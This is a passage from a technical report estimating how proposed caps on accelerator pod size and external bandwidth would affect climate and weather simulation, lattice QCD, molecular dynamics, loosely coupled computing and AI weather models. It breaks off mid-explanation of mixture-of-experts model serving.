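Even when a model fits in a pod, its input data and results have to pass through the pod's external link. A 1 Mbit/s link carries 10.8 GB a day, enough for about 540 uncompressed global maps of one variable at 10 km. A pod that simulates 640 days each day could therefore not send out even one map per simulated day. Forecasting would be worse off, because the starting state of ICON's 10 km atmosphere takes up about 45 GB, which would need four days to enter the pod under limit B, compared with six minutes under limit C. Compression would help, and a climate centre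 could keep its storage inside the pod, but a weather service would probably need an exception to limit B or a way to prepare the starting state within the pod.

### Machines without accelerators

Modellers could also use ordinary processors (CPUs), which a limit on AI chips alone would not affect. Saint-Martin and colleagues simulated the global atmosphere from 1976 to 2099 on a 2.6 km grid without accelerators. Their model, ARP-GEM, ran at 200 simulated days per day on 110 nodes, each with two 64-core CPUs. The whole simulation used about 2% of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service.

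ARP-GEM is fast partly because it simplifies the problem. It takes sea temperatures from another model's results instead of simulating an ocean. This also let the researchers divide the 124 years into four parts, which is harder with a simulated ocean because its state carries over from year to year. ARP-GEM also assumes that pressure balances the weight of the air above, which allows longer time steps but leaves out rapid vertical acceleration. Liang and colleagues consider this assumption invalid for grids finer than about 4 km. ARP-GEM ranked among the best models in a comparison of six long-term climate averages, including rainfall and cloud cover, but those averages do not show whether it simulates individual storms correctly.

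More detailed models can also run on CPUs, but at a higher cost. The Japanese model NICAM simulated about a year per day on a 3.5 km grid, using 40,960 CPU nodes, about a quarter of the Fugaku supercomputer. For the 10 km version of ICON, Klocke and colleagues found that CPUs needed 4.4 times as much power as GPUs to finish in the same time. A country that wanted kilometre-scale projections could still produce them under strict limits on accelerators, but it would have to build or keep large CPU machines and pay for the extra electricity.

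### What a coarser grid would cost

Coarsening the grid from 1 km to 5 or 10 km would make storms harder to simulate. Limits B and C would leave modellers with grids slightly too coarse for deep convection, which models start to simulate directly at 4 to 5 km. Klocke and colleagues particularly want to study how small, fast events, such as afternoon thunderstorms caused by heating of the land, affect the slower movement of carbon through forests, soils and the ocean. They estimate that the full JUPITER machine could run three 30-year simulations of each of two future warming scenarios, on a 1.25 km grid, in a little under half a year. That project would not be possible under any of the three limits if it had to stay within single pods.

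People in places that coarse models barely represent would lose local information. ARP-GEM's fine grid shows rainfall patterns around mountains and on small islands such as Réunion and Moorea. The model projects different rainfall changes over France's overseas islands than the coarser model that supplied its sea temperatures. Saint-Martin and colleagues think coarser models alone could hardly have predicted some of these changes, but with only one simulation they cannot say how certain the changes are.

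Weather forecasting would lose less, because many useful forecasts already come from coarser grids. 赵 reports that SD3 produces a ten-day global forecast at 12 km in about 85 minutes on 12 nodes. Those nodes contain 96 accelerators, fewer than limit B allows in a pod. In September 2025, the 12 km version closely predicted the track of Super Typhoon Ragasa. The 1.5 km version added detail about the storm's structure, reproducing its eyewall and spiral rain bands 16 hours ahead.

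Forecasters can keep some of that detail by using small cells only where they need them. Since 2021, SD3's operators have run a version twice a day with 2.5 km cells over China and an average of 6 km worldwide. It has a sixteenth as many columns as the 1.5 km version. With the same number of columns per chip as in the smallest 1.5 km test, it would need 192 accelerators, so it might fit in a pod of 128 if each chip had somewhat more memory. This approach suits a national weather service better than climate research, where small-scale events in one region can affect the rest of the world.

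The limits would affect production simulations as well as record attempts. ETH Zurich's *Faster climate models, accurate weather forecasts* (2026) reports that researchers have modernised a leading weather and climate model and are using it for production simulations on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips.

### Doubts about kilometre-scale models

Some researchers doubt that kilometre-scale grids are the best use of so much computing. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a 3 km grid resolves only deep convection. Shallow clouds, generally less than 3 km deep, need cells of 10 to 100 metres, so a kilometre-scale model must still approximate them. Modellers must also adjust the remaining approximations to match observations, which takes many trial runs, and each run on a fine grid takes a lot of computing.

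*Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* raises the related objection that kilometre-scale models take too much computing to run in large ensembles, which are sets of simulations with slightly different starting conditions or assumptions. Ensembles help researchers separate the effects of warming from natural variation. Saint-Martin and colleagues similarly think several 20-year simulations with different sea temperatures would have been a better use of computing time than their own 124-year run, whose length they chose to match the protocol of the French climate services.

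These objections are strongest for large-scale averages, such as global temperature, and weakest for extreme rainfall and small islands, where fine grids help most. They also make pods look less harmful to climate science. Under limit B, the 20,480 chips that ran ICON's record simulation would form 160 pods, which could run 160 separate 10 km simulations at once if each pod had its own storage.

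## What would particle-physics and molecular simulations lose?

Particle physicists would lose more than climate scientists. Lattice QCD, the standard method for calculating the effects of the strong nuclear force, would need about five times as much bandwidth between pods as a large language model needed in training. Its biggest calculations would take decades or longer inside one pod. Most molecular simulations already run on a few accelerators and would lose little.

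### One long chain of calculations

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. At low energies the force is too strong for the usual approximations, so physicists calculate its effects on a lattice, a grid with three dimensions of space and one of time. They use the results to interpret experiments that could reveal unknown particles or forces.

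The work has two phases. A computer first generates many configurations, which are random snapshots of the gluon field that carries the force. In the second phase, called measurement, physicists calculate particle properties on each configuration and average the results. Clark, Hanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces*, needed roughly 1,000 independent configurations for each choice of grid spacing, volume and quark mass.

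Generation is serial because the computer makes each configuration by altering the previous one, in a sequence known as a Markov chain. Each update must finish before the next can start, so more processors help only if they share the work of a single update, which is called strong scaling. One update takes between ten minutes and an hour on hundreds or thousands of GPUs, according to *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale* (Joó, Jung and colleagues, 2019). Each update requires hundreds of solutions of the equation for quarks moving through the field. Each solution takes many iterations, and the processors exchange halos in every iteration.

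Climate modellers can fall back on a coarser grid, but physicists need some fine grids because they calculate at several spacings and extrapolate to zero. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (Aarts, Bali and colleagues, 2026) explains that finer grids also need longer chains of updates to produce each independent configuration, because successive configurations stay alike for longer as the spacing shrinks.

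### The bandwidth of a four-dimensional halo

A four-dimensional block has a large surface relative to its volume. A block with 32 points along each edge contains about a million points, and its eight faces contain 262,144, or a quarter as many. The six faces of a three-dimensional cube with a million points contain 6% as many.

Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues (2022), in *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier*, count 1,320 arithmetic operations per point each time the program applies the quark equation. For every point on a face, a processor sends 12 numbers, or 48 bytes in single precision. An accelerator that sustains 2 trillion operations a second would finish a block of 32⁴ points in 0.69 milliseconds and would have to send 12.6 MB in that time. It would therefore need to send and receive at 18 GB/s each, or about 145 Gbit/s.

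Measurements support this arithmetic. For a four-GPU server that holds one such block and performs 10 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic gives 182 GB/s, counting both directions. Boyle and colleagues measured 180 GB/s on servers with that performance, about 90% of what their network cards could carry. By the previous section's estimate, ICON's halos would use about 1% of the capacity of JUPITER's links.

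The next table applies the calculation to a pod in the middle of a larger lattice, with one 32⁴ block on each accelerator.

| | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the pod | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 | 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 |
| Data leaving the pod per exchange | 101 MB | 503 MB | 321 MB |
| Bandwidth needed for full speed | 1,160 Gbit/s | 5,800 Gbit/s | 3,700 Gbit/s |
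| Time to send the data | 0.03 seconds | 67 minutes | 2.6 seconds |
| Slowdown | 48 times | 5.8 million times | 3,700 times |

Overlapping communication with computation would barely help, because the computation takes less than a millisecond. Even limit A, which would slow ICON by about a third, would make it pointless to spread a lattice over several pods.

To run lattice QCD across pods at full speed, the pod of 128 would need 727 GB/s in each direction. The groups of 128 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed about 135 GB/s, since they had to exchange about 810 GB every six seconds, assuming two bytes per parameter. Any bandwidth limit loose enough for full-speed lattice QCD would also allow ordinary pretraining across pods.

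Lattice physicists had trouble with slow networks long before they used accelerators such as GPUs. The designers of PACS-CS, a machine built for lattice QCD in the 2000s, rejected inexpensive gigabit Ethernet as too slow and gave each node 750 MB/s instead, according to *The PACS-CS Project*. Under Limit C, 72 modern GPUs would share a sixth of that. Cori, an American supercomputer, delivered 11 GB/s per node, but lattice QCD required 64 GB/s, according to *Machines and Algorithms* (2017).

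Better solvers have made latency more important too. Multigrid solvers use coarse versions of the lattice to speed up the solution on the fine one. Aarts and colleagues report that these solvers cut the computing needed for one code's simulations tenfold. But the coarse versions leave each processor so little to compute that it spends more of its time waiting for messages.

### Generating configurations in one pod

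Martins and colleagues measured how much simulations on LUMI slow down with fewer accelerators. On a 128⁴ lattice, 1,024 GPU dies ran 3.7 times as fast as 128 dies and 7 times as fast as 64. The same simulation would therefore take nearly four times as long on a pod of 128 as on 1,024 dies, and between four and seven times as long on a pod of 72. They simulated a simpler theory than QCD, so the ratios for QCD may differ.

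They also advise against giving each die a block smaller than 16⁴. By that rule, a 64³ × 128 lattice, at the small end of current work, can use at most 512 accelerators, so confining it to a pod of 128 would slow it at most fourfold. A 128³ × 256 lattice could use 8,192 accelerators, so the same limit might slow it by a factor of up to 64.

Absolute running times are more discouraging. *CompF2* (Boyle, Pedro and Qiang, 2022) lists estimates of the computing that proposed simulations would need, in exaflop-hours. One exaflop-hour is an hour of computing at 10¹⁸ operations a second. The table converts three of these estimates into years of computing on one pod, at 2 trillion operations a second per accelerator.

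| Lattice | Cost (exaflop-hours) | Limit A (as a hard cap) | Limit B | Limit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64³ × 128 | 25 | 89 years | 11 years | 20 years |
| 96³ × 192 | 120 | 430 years | 53 years | 95 years |
| 256³ × 512 | 12,000 | 43,000 years | 5,300 years | 9,500 years |

The estimates are for an accurate but computationally demanding way of representing quarks, and the assumed speed is based on A100s, which are slower than the chips these pods would use. Even if the calculations ran five times faster, the middle row would take about a decade under limit B and two decades under limit C. The last row is a calculation for B mesons, which are particles that contain a heavy bottom quark. It is already beyond current machines, and the gluon field alone would fill about 5 TB of memory.

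Physicists have tried generating configurations on a single server. *Simulation of dynamical (u,d,s,c) domain-wall/overlap quarks at the physical point* (2018) describes a run on one Nvidia DGX-1, which has eight GPUs. Each update took about a day, and the run produced about 50 updates after the Markov chain had settled. A thousand updates at that speed would take nearly three years and would yield fewer than a thousand independent configurations, because neighbouring ones are correlated.

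### Measurement fits much better

Measurement can be split into separate jobs because each configuration can be analyzed independently. Joó and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 GPUs for each solution of the quark equation, and found that clusters with cheaper networks were very cost-effective for measurement.

Clark and colleagues took this furthest on El Capitan, an American supercomputer. They divided the measurements for one set of 1,000 configurations, on a 64³ × 192 lattice, into 192,000 independent jobs of eight nodes, or 32 GPUs, each. They tested jobs on 6 to 128 nodes and gained little speed beyond eight. Running many jobs side by side, though, scaled almost perfectly to 10,752 nodes. A pod under limit B could hold four such jobs, and one under limit C could hold two. Limit A allows only 16 accelerators, fewer than the 24 in their smallest test, so the software might need changes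 to fit.

Clark and colleagues designed the jobs this way because new supercomputers have very powerful nodes and relatively slow networks between them. They suggest that future machines might have fast links within a small cluster of nodes and slow links to distant ones, an arrangement similar to pods.

Limit B would still hinder measurement because data would reach the pods too slowly. A configuration on this lattice takes up about 29 GB in double precision and would take 2.7 days to send at 1 Mbit/s, so sending 1,000 of them into one pod would take more than seven years. Under limit C, each configuration would take four minutes. As with climate data, storage inside the pod would avoid most of this delay, but lattice physicists share configurations between institutions and reuse them for many years.

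Simulations of the early universe often use similar methods on three-dimensional grids, which have proportionally smaller halos. Florio and Sattler (*TempLat*, 2026) report excellent strong and weak scaling on GPUs for their software. Memory would be the main constraint on the largest of these simulations. Florio and Sattler mention runs by another code, HILA, with 16,384 cells along each edge. Storing one single-precision number per cell takes 18 TB, more than any of the three pods can hold.

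### Molecular dynamics and latency

Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of every atom in a protein, a virus or a piece of material. The program calculates the forces on the atoms, moves them slightly and repeats. Each step covers one or two femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds each), so a microsecond of motion takes about 500 million steps. GROMACS, one of the most widely used codes, takes 100 to 200 microseconds per step at its fastest on several GPUs. At that speed, simulating a microsecond takes 14 to 28 hours, and simulating a millisecond, the timescale of some biological processes, takes two to three years.

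Adding atoms would keep more processors busy, but it would not help a biologist who wants to simulate one protein for longer. That requires computing each step faster, and when a step takes 100 microseconds, small delays matter. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the sources of delay in GROMACS, which exchanged halos along the three dimensions one after another. For each exchange, the CPU waited for the GPU to pack the data, started the message, waited for the reply and then gave the GPU its next task. Starting a GPU task or copying memory typically takes 2 to 10 microseconds.

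In the redesigned version, the GPU starts the transfers itself. It packs and sends data in one operation, and data that do not depend on an earlier exchange leave immediately. By using the same links better, the redesign made GROMACS up to 1.5 times as fast within a server, up to twice as fast across servers linked by NVLink, and up to 1.3 times as fast across servers linked by InfiniBand, a common supercomputer network.

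Pod-boundary equipment could easily undo such gains. If it added 200 microseconds to each message, as in the earlier global-sum example, a single message would take as long as a whole step. Limited bandwidth would also slow the simulation. Suppose two pods share a system of a million atoms at the density of water, in which atoms affect each other directly up to 1.2 nanometres away. Each pod would send about 1.3 MB per step. With 200-microsecond steps and no added latency, the simulation would run about 3 times slower under limit A, 50 times slower under limit C and 50,000 times slower under limit B. These figures leave out long-range electrical forces, which need communication among many processors.

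Few users would have to split a system in this way. Doijade and colleagues describe biological simulations of tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms as common, and those of millions to tens of millions as increasingly common. They find that communication starts to limit GROMACS's speed when each GPU has fewer than about 100,000 to 200,000 atoms. By that measure, 16 GPUs are enough for 1.6 to 3.2 million atoms, 72 for 7 to 14 million and 128 for 13 to 26 million. More GPUs could still add some speed, but with diminishing returns. A ten-million-atom simulation could use 50 to 100 GPUs efficiently, so a cap of 16 would slow it three- to sixfold, while limits B and C would hardly affect it.

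Special-purpose hardware can compute each simulation step much faster. Cerebras builds processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, which can hold a simulation without any external network. Anton 3, built by D. E. Shaw Research for molecular dynamics, connects many custom chips with very fast links. A rule that covered all accelerators could severely impair Anton 3, while one limited to AI chips would not affect it.

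### Algorithms that communicate less

Lattice physicists already have strong reasons to reduce communication between nodes. Boyle and colleagues note that the ratio of a node's arithmetic speed to its network bandwidth has risen from around one to around a thousand over about twenty years. If new algorithms can cope with that trend, they might also cope with pods.

One approach is to solve the quark equation separately on each processor's block, ignoring the neighbours. This gives a rough guess, which an outer solver then corrects with full communication. Babich, Shi and colleagues tested this on a 32³ × 256 lattice in *Scaling Lattice QCD beyond 100 GPUs* (2011). The ordinary solver stopped scaling at 32 GPUs, where it was still faster than the new one. The new solver was 1.52 times as fast as the ordinary one on 64 GPUs and 1.64 times as fast on 256, where it also reached its limit because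 the outer solver still had to communicate. That gain is useful on a supercomputer but very small beside the 3,700-fold shortfall under limit C.

A more radical method, described by Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues in *Algorithms for Domain Wall Fermions* (2022), changes the Markov chain itself. It freezes the gluon field along the boundaries between nodes during each update, so that each node can do most of its work alone. It then shifts the lattice by a random amount to move the boundaries before the next update. The drawback is statistical, because the frozen part of the field does not change and successive configurations may stay alike for longer. Large blocks limit this effect. Freezing the outermost layer of a 128-accelerator pod, with 32⁴ points on each accelerator, would freeze less than 8% of the pod's points.

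Some calculations would still involve the whole lattice. If each update needed ten such solutions of 1,000 iterations each, which is plausible but assumed, the transfers would take about 5 minutes per update under limit A, 7 hours under limit C and 15 months under limit B. Quark equations with a fifth dimension, for which the method was designed, could take up to 16 times as long. Limit A would then be tolerable for many lattices, limit C would be very slow, and limit B would remain hopeless. However, the method is far from proven at this scale. The published test reproduced the standard algorithm's results, but on a 16³ × 48 lattice divided between two GPUs.

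Physicists could also run a separate chain in each pod, with no communication between pods. Each chain's early updates depend on its artificial starting point, so physicists discard them. Suppose they discard the first 500 updates of each chain and need to keep 1,000 in total. A single chain needs 1,500 updates. Ten chains need 600 each, so they finish 2.5 times faster but use four times as much computing in total. Adding more chains could never make the run more than three times faster, because each chain must still complete its first 500 updates.

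Running separate chains would help least on fine lattices, where help is most needed. Chains there take longer to become independent of their starting points, and some large-scale features of the field can almost stop changing. Many short chains might then all keep the same unrepresentative features, and averaging them would not remove the error. Separate chains suit coarser lattices, where each pod can also work on a different spacing, volume or quark mass. Machine learning might eventually produce independent configurations directly, but Aarts and colleagues report that most of this work is still on models with fewer than four dimensions.

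For molecules, the equivalent is to run many short simulations instead of one long one, as volunteer-computing projects do. This works well for a sudden, random event. If a protein changes shape once a millisecond on average, a thousand one-microsecond simulations should together catch about one change. It works less well for a process with many slow stages, because no short run can show the whole sequence. Researchers must start new runs from intermediate states and join the pieces with a statistical model, which can give wrong results if they have missed an important state. Doijade and colleagues note that researchers routinely combine sets of simulations with strong scaling, but still consider faster steps critical for getting results sooner.

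## Which workloads would hardly notice the limits?

Loosely coupled work, which splits into tasks that run for minutes or hours without exchanging data, would lose little under limit C unless its tasks need very large amounts of data. Limit B would delay many more tasks, because a 1 Mbit/s link can take days to deliver their inputs. Most jobs at computing centres are small enough for a pod, but big jobs use most of the hours on the largest machines. AI models can now do some weather forecasting on a single accelerator, though they are still trained on the output of tightly coupled physics models.

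### A test on three tasks

The boundary link doesn't slow a pod down if each task takes longer to compute than its data takes to cross the link, because the pod can fetch the next task's data while it works. Limit B allows the pod 10.8 GB a day, or 84 MB for each of its 128 accelerators. Limit C allows a thousand times as much data per pod, or 150 GB per accelerator.

| Task | Input data | Limit B: time to compute | Limit B: time to move | Limit C: time to compute | Limit C: time to move |
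|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking a million molecules | 0.1 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 3.9 hours | 1 second |
| One 15-day weather forecast | 45 GB | 34 minutes | 4 days | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| 1,600 jobs on collision events | 3.2 TB | 83 minutes | 10 months | 83 minutes | 7 hours |

Docking programs calculate how well candidate drug molecules fit into a protein. In the table, each accelerator is assumed to test one molecule a second, receiving a 100-byte text formula and returning a score. This passes under both limits, but under limit B, sending a 5 kB three-dimensional structure for each molecule instead would take 11 hours, five times as long as the computing.

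The weather forecast uses the earlier figures for ICON on a 10 km grid. The forecast passes easily under limit C, but under limit B its starting data would take about 180 times as long to arrive as the forecast takes to run.

Particle physicists can analyse each collision separately, so their jobs never need to communicate with each other. *Towards an Introspective Dynamic Model of Globally Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (2025) reports that jobs on a particle-physics grid typically use thousands of CPU-seconds, and that datasets range from a few gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes. The table assumes 5,000 CPU-seconds and 2 GB per job, with 1,600 processor cores in the pod's servers. With these assumptions, the work fails the test under both limits, and limit C would make it about five times slower.

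Traffic on the real grid supports this result. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider at more than 170 centres. According to CERN, it has about 1.4 million cores, runs over 2 million tasks a day and has transferred data between sites at more than 260 GB/s. That peak equals 1.5 Mbit/s per core, so one core's share would exceed limit B's allowance for a whole pod. TRIUMF (2024) gives a more typical 260 PB a month, or about 0.6 Mbit/s per core. At that rate, a pod with 1,600 cores would only just fit within limit C. Jobs also read data from storage at their own site, where CIEMAT puts the bandwidth between computers and storage at roughly 1 Tbit/s.

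Storage inside the pod would help if physicists analysed the same data many times. They could also carry in disks by hand, since one 20 TB disk holds as much as limit B's link delivers in five years. But inspectors would have to make sure nobody used disks to pass training updates between pods.

### Work that already runs in separate pieces

Folding@home simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers, and in 2020 it exceeded 10^18 operations a second over ordinary internet connections. If each task moved 10 MB and kept one accelerator busy for four hours, a pod under limit B would need 0.7 Mbit/s, just within the limit.

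Film studios can render each frame separately, but all the frames in a shot may use the same large files of shapes and textures. Moving 100 GB of scene data would take 13 minutes under limit C and nine days under limit B. Monte Carlo calculations, which average the results of many random trials, usually need far less data. A bank can price a contract by simulating millions of price movements from a short list of market figures. A radiotherapy program that estimates a patient's dose by simulating individual particles might need a 100 MB scan, which would take less than a second to arrive under limit C and 13 minutes under limit B.

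### Jobs and hours at computing centres

Some centres run almost only loosely coupled work. Users of the French particle-physics computing centre submitted 44.7 million jobs in 2024, and *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) shows that 89.9% of jobs ran on one core. The queue for high-throughput work, meaning large numbers of separate jobs, used 96.6% of the processor time. Only 0.1% of jobs went to the GPU queue, so limits on AI chips would barely affect this centre at present.

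General-purpose centres run larger jobs, though many would still fit in a pod. ARCHER2's *Current System Load* gives job sizes on the British national supercomputer, weighted by use. In September 2026, half the computing time went to jobs on 1,024 cores (8 nodes) or fewer, and three quarters to jobs on 6,165 cores (about 48 nodes) or fewer. EPCC's *Overview of the ARCHER2 system* lists 5,860 nodes with 128 cores each. VASP, a program for simulating materials, used 20.6% of the computing time, more than any other program, and its median job ran on four nodes.

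ARCHER2's main nodes have no accelerators, so the comparison with a pod is rough. Forty-eight of its nodes have the same peak 64-bit arithmetic speed as about seven H100s, which would fit even under limit A. Memory could be a tighter constraint, because 48 nodes typically have about 13 TB, more than the 10 TB in a pod of 128 H100s. A job that filled that memory would not fit under limit B, even though it needs little arithmetic.

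Job counts can give a very misleading picture of how a centre spends its time. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) examined 75,703 GPU jobs on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, during March 2025. Of these, 85% used a single node with four GPUs. These single-node jobs averaged about 55 minutes, so they used roughly 59,000 node-hours, about 4% of what Perlmutter's 1,792 GPU nodes could supply in a month.

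A cluster for developing language models shows a similar split. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports that 76.9% of its jobs ran on one node. Jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of the GPU time. Each node has eight GPUs, so all of these larger jobs would exceed limit B's pod.

Frontier, one of the largest American supercomputers, is even further from the pod model. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs it, reports that 57.55% of node-hours in 2024 went to jobs that used at least a fifth of the machine, down from 79.08% in 2023. A fifth of Frontier is about 1,880 nodes with 7,500 GPUs, nearly 60 times as many accelerators as limit B allows in a pod.

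Even on Frontier, most jobs are much smaller than this. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) counts 331,640 multi-node jobs from the two main allocation programmes in 2024. Dividing those programmes' 62 million node-hours by that count gives about 190 node-hours per job, which a job on a fifth of the machine would use in six minutes.

These records give the size of each job but not how much its parts communicate, so they don't show what share of supercomputing is loosely coupled. A large job may be a bundle of independent tasks, like many of the lattice QCD measurements described earlier. OLCF encourages bundling by giving priority to jobs that use at least a fifth of the machine. Therefore, 57.55% is an upper estimate of the share of time spent on tightly coupled jobs of that size, although smaller jobs can also be tightly coupled and too big for a pod.

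### Weather ensembles

Weather services run ensembles of forecasts because small errors in the starting data can grow into large errors in the forecast. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) describes the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces 51 forecasts four times a day, on a 9 km grid and up to 15 days ahead. Each forecast runs independently of the others.

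Each forecast could therefore have its own pod. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares models from weather centres around the world, including ten global physics models with grids of about 7 to 20 km. By the earlier memory estimate for ICON, grids of this size would fit in a pod under limit B or C. At ICON's estimated speed, 51 pods of 128 accelerators each could finish a 15-day ensemble in a little over half an hour.

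Collecting the results would be easy under limit C. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' archive holds 42 sets of forecasts in 31 TB, or about 6 GB per ten-day forecast, even though it uses a reduced grid and keeps only one snapshot every six hours. Sending 6 GB takes under a minute at 1 Gbit/s and 13 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Under limit B, a centre that starts a new ensemble every six hours would fall further behind with each one unless it processed the results inside the pods and sent out only summaries.

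### AI weather models

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how conditions usually change over the next few hours, then applies this repeatedly to forecast days ahead, instead of solving the equations of physics for each forecast. Lee reports in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (2026) that Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. A weather service could run such a model on a single accelerator of the kind the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

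Training also takes few chips. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which equal about nine H100s in peak speed. At half of peak speed, the run would use about 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft requires approval and monitoring. The training data are a bigger problem under limit B. Forty years of global weather on a 0.25-degree grid, with about 80 maps every six hours, takes up around 20 TB. Loading it into a pod would take almost two days under limit C and five years under limit B.

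Lee reports that the operational AI model at NOAA, the American weather agency, uses 0.3% as much computing as the agency's physics model. Kocsis and Baran report that ECMWF's AI model uses about a thousandth as much energy as its physics model. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) cites figures for AI models ranging from 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year, including training, but found no published measurements of the energy these models use to produce a forecast.

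### How good the substitutes are

AI models are strongest at predicting where tropical cyclones will go. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September Google DeepMind's model had predicted the year's Atlantic and Pacific hurricane tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center. In a University at Albany test on 385 storms from 2022 to 2026, Google's cyclone model beat NOAA's hurricane models at one to five days ahead but tended to underestimate how strong storms would become, according to 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026). Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of its model, so forecasting services with no training cluster can use it.

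Local wind is harder for AI models to forecast. Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's AI and physics ensembles at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025, and the physics ensemble was substantially better at every forecast length. Statistical correction removed much of the difference, and the physics ensemble's remaining advantage was significant mostly in the first few days. The AI model's 30 km grid, more than three times as coarse as the physics model's, may explain part of the gap.

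ECMWF's physics model also consistently beat three AI models, including GraphCast, at forecasting record heat, cold and wind, according to a May 2026 study in *Science Advances* that Lee describes. Forecasts of these extremes matter most for public safety, but AI models learn from past weather, which contains few or no comparable events.

Average error scores can also hide AI models' tendency to smooth out small features. Training encourages this because a model that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place is penalized twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that didn't occur. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that every AI model in their comparison had too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 km by the tenth day of the forecast. One Chinese model had the lowest errors after a week because it removed detail that it could not predict. They also note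 that AI models produce only some of the variables that weather services need.

Forecasters therefore get good results from combining physics and AI models. In the hybrids that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues tested, a physics model supplies the detail while an AI forecast steers its large-scale winds and temperatures. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) found that the spread of forecasts matched their actual errors better when a British physics ensemble was combined with ECMWF's AI ensemble than when it was combined with ECMWF's physics ensemble. Both approaches still need a physics model, but that model might fit within a pod.

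### Where the training data come from

Most AI weather models learn from reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physics model. In McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues' comparison, five of the six AI models learned from ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis and the sixth from a German one. Some other models also learn directly from the output of physics simulations, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). The starting conditions for a forecast usually come from a physics-based analysis as well.

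This dependence should be a limited problem under pod limits. ERA5 has a grid of about 31 km, and the AI model trained on the German data works at 13 km, both coarse enough for physics models to fit in a pod. The existing archives would also remain available. AI models may also come to depend less on physics-based starting conditions. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes bringing an AI system that forecasts directly from observations into real-time use.

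Kilometre-scale climate simulation has no comparable substitute. Modellers can check a weather forecast against what happened a few days later, but they have no observations of a much warmer climate to train an AI model on. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* reports slower progress on AI models of the whole Earth system than on weather forecasting. Modellers could train an AI model on kilometre-scale physics simulations instead, but under all three limits they would struggle to produce enough of them.

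## How many linked chips does it take to serve a large model cheaply?

The cheapest published systems spread one copy of a large model over roughly 70 to 160 accelerators. Limits B and C allow pods of about that size, so their pod limits would add little to the cost of serving such a model. Limit A allows about as many chips as one or two ordinary servers hold. It would often make answers two to four times as expensive and would rule out the largest models almost entirely.

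### Why companies serve many users at once

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is called prefill. It then generates the answer in a phase called decode, where each new token takes another pass through the model. The accelerators must read the model's parameters, or weights, from memory in every pass. They do very little arithmetic with each weight, so they spend most of decode waiting for memory.

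DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, both from the Chinese company DeepSeek, share a design with 671 billion parameters. Each token uses 37 billion of them, so at one byte per parameter, writing one token for one user means reading 37 GB. A server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs can read 64 TB a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026). It would take about 0.6 milliseconds to read the parameters but only about 2 microseconds, at peak speed, to do the arithmetic.

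Companies reduce the data read per token by generating tokens for many users in the same pass. A batch of 1,000 users needs nearly all 671 GB of the model, because different tokens use different parts of it. Reading everything takes about 10 milliseconds, but the pass produces 1,000 tokens, so the server reads 0.67 GB per token instead of 37 GB, a 55-fold reduction.

Memory limits batch size. For each user, the accelerators store a KV cache, a record of the conversation so far, so that they don't have to reprocess it for every new token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts this cache at 70 KB per token of conversation for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. An 8,000-token conversation therefore takes about 0.6 GB with DeepSeek-V3 and 4 GB with Llama.

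Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, which made each token about 30 times as expensive.

### How a mixture of experts uses the links

Most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers contain 256 experts each. In each of those layers, a small component called the router picks eight of these experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token.

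This design reduces arithmetic but needs larger batches. Each expert receives on average one token in 32, so a batch must contain 1,024 tokens to give each expert an average of 32. In a conventional (dense) model, every token uses all the weights, so a batch of 32 is enough to share each read of the weights among 32 tokens.

Expert parallelism, which places the experts on different accelerators, makes such large batches practical. For each token, the following steps take place in every MoE layer:

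1. The GPU that holds the user's KV cache works out how the token relates to the earlier conversation, and the router picks eight experts.
2. The GPU sends the token's current state, a list of 7,168 numbers, to the GPUs that hold those experts (dispatch).
3. The experts process it.
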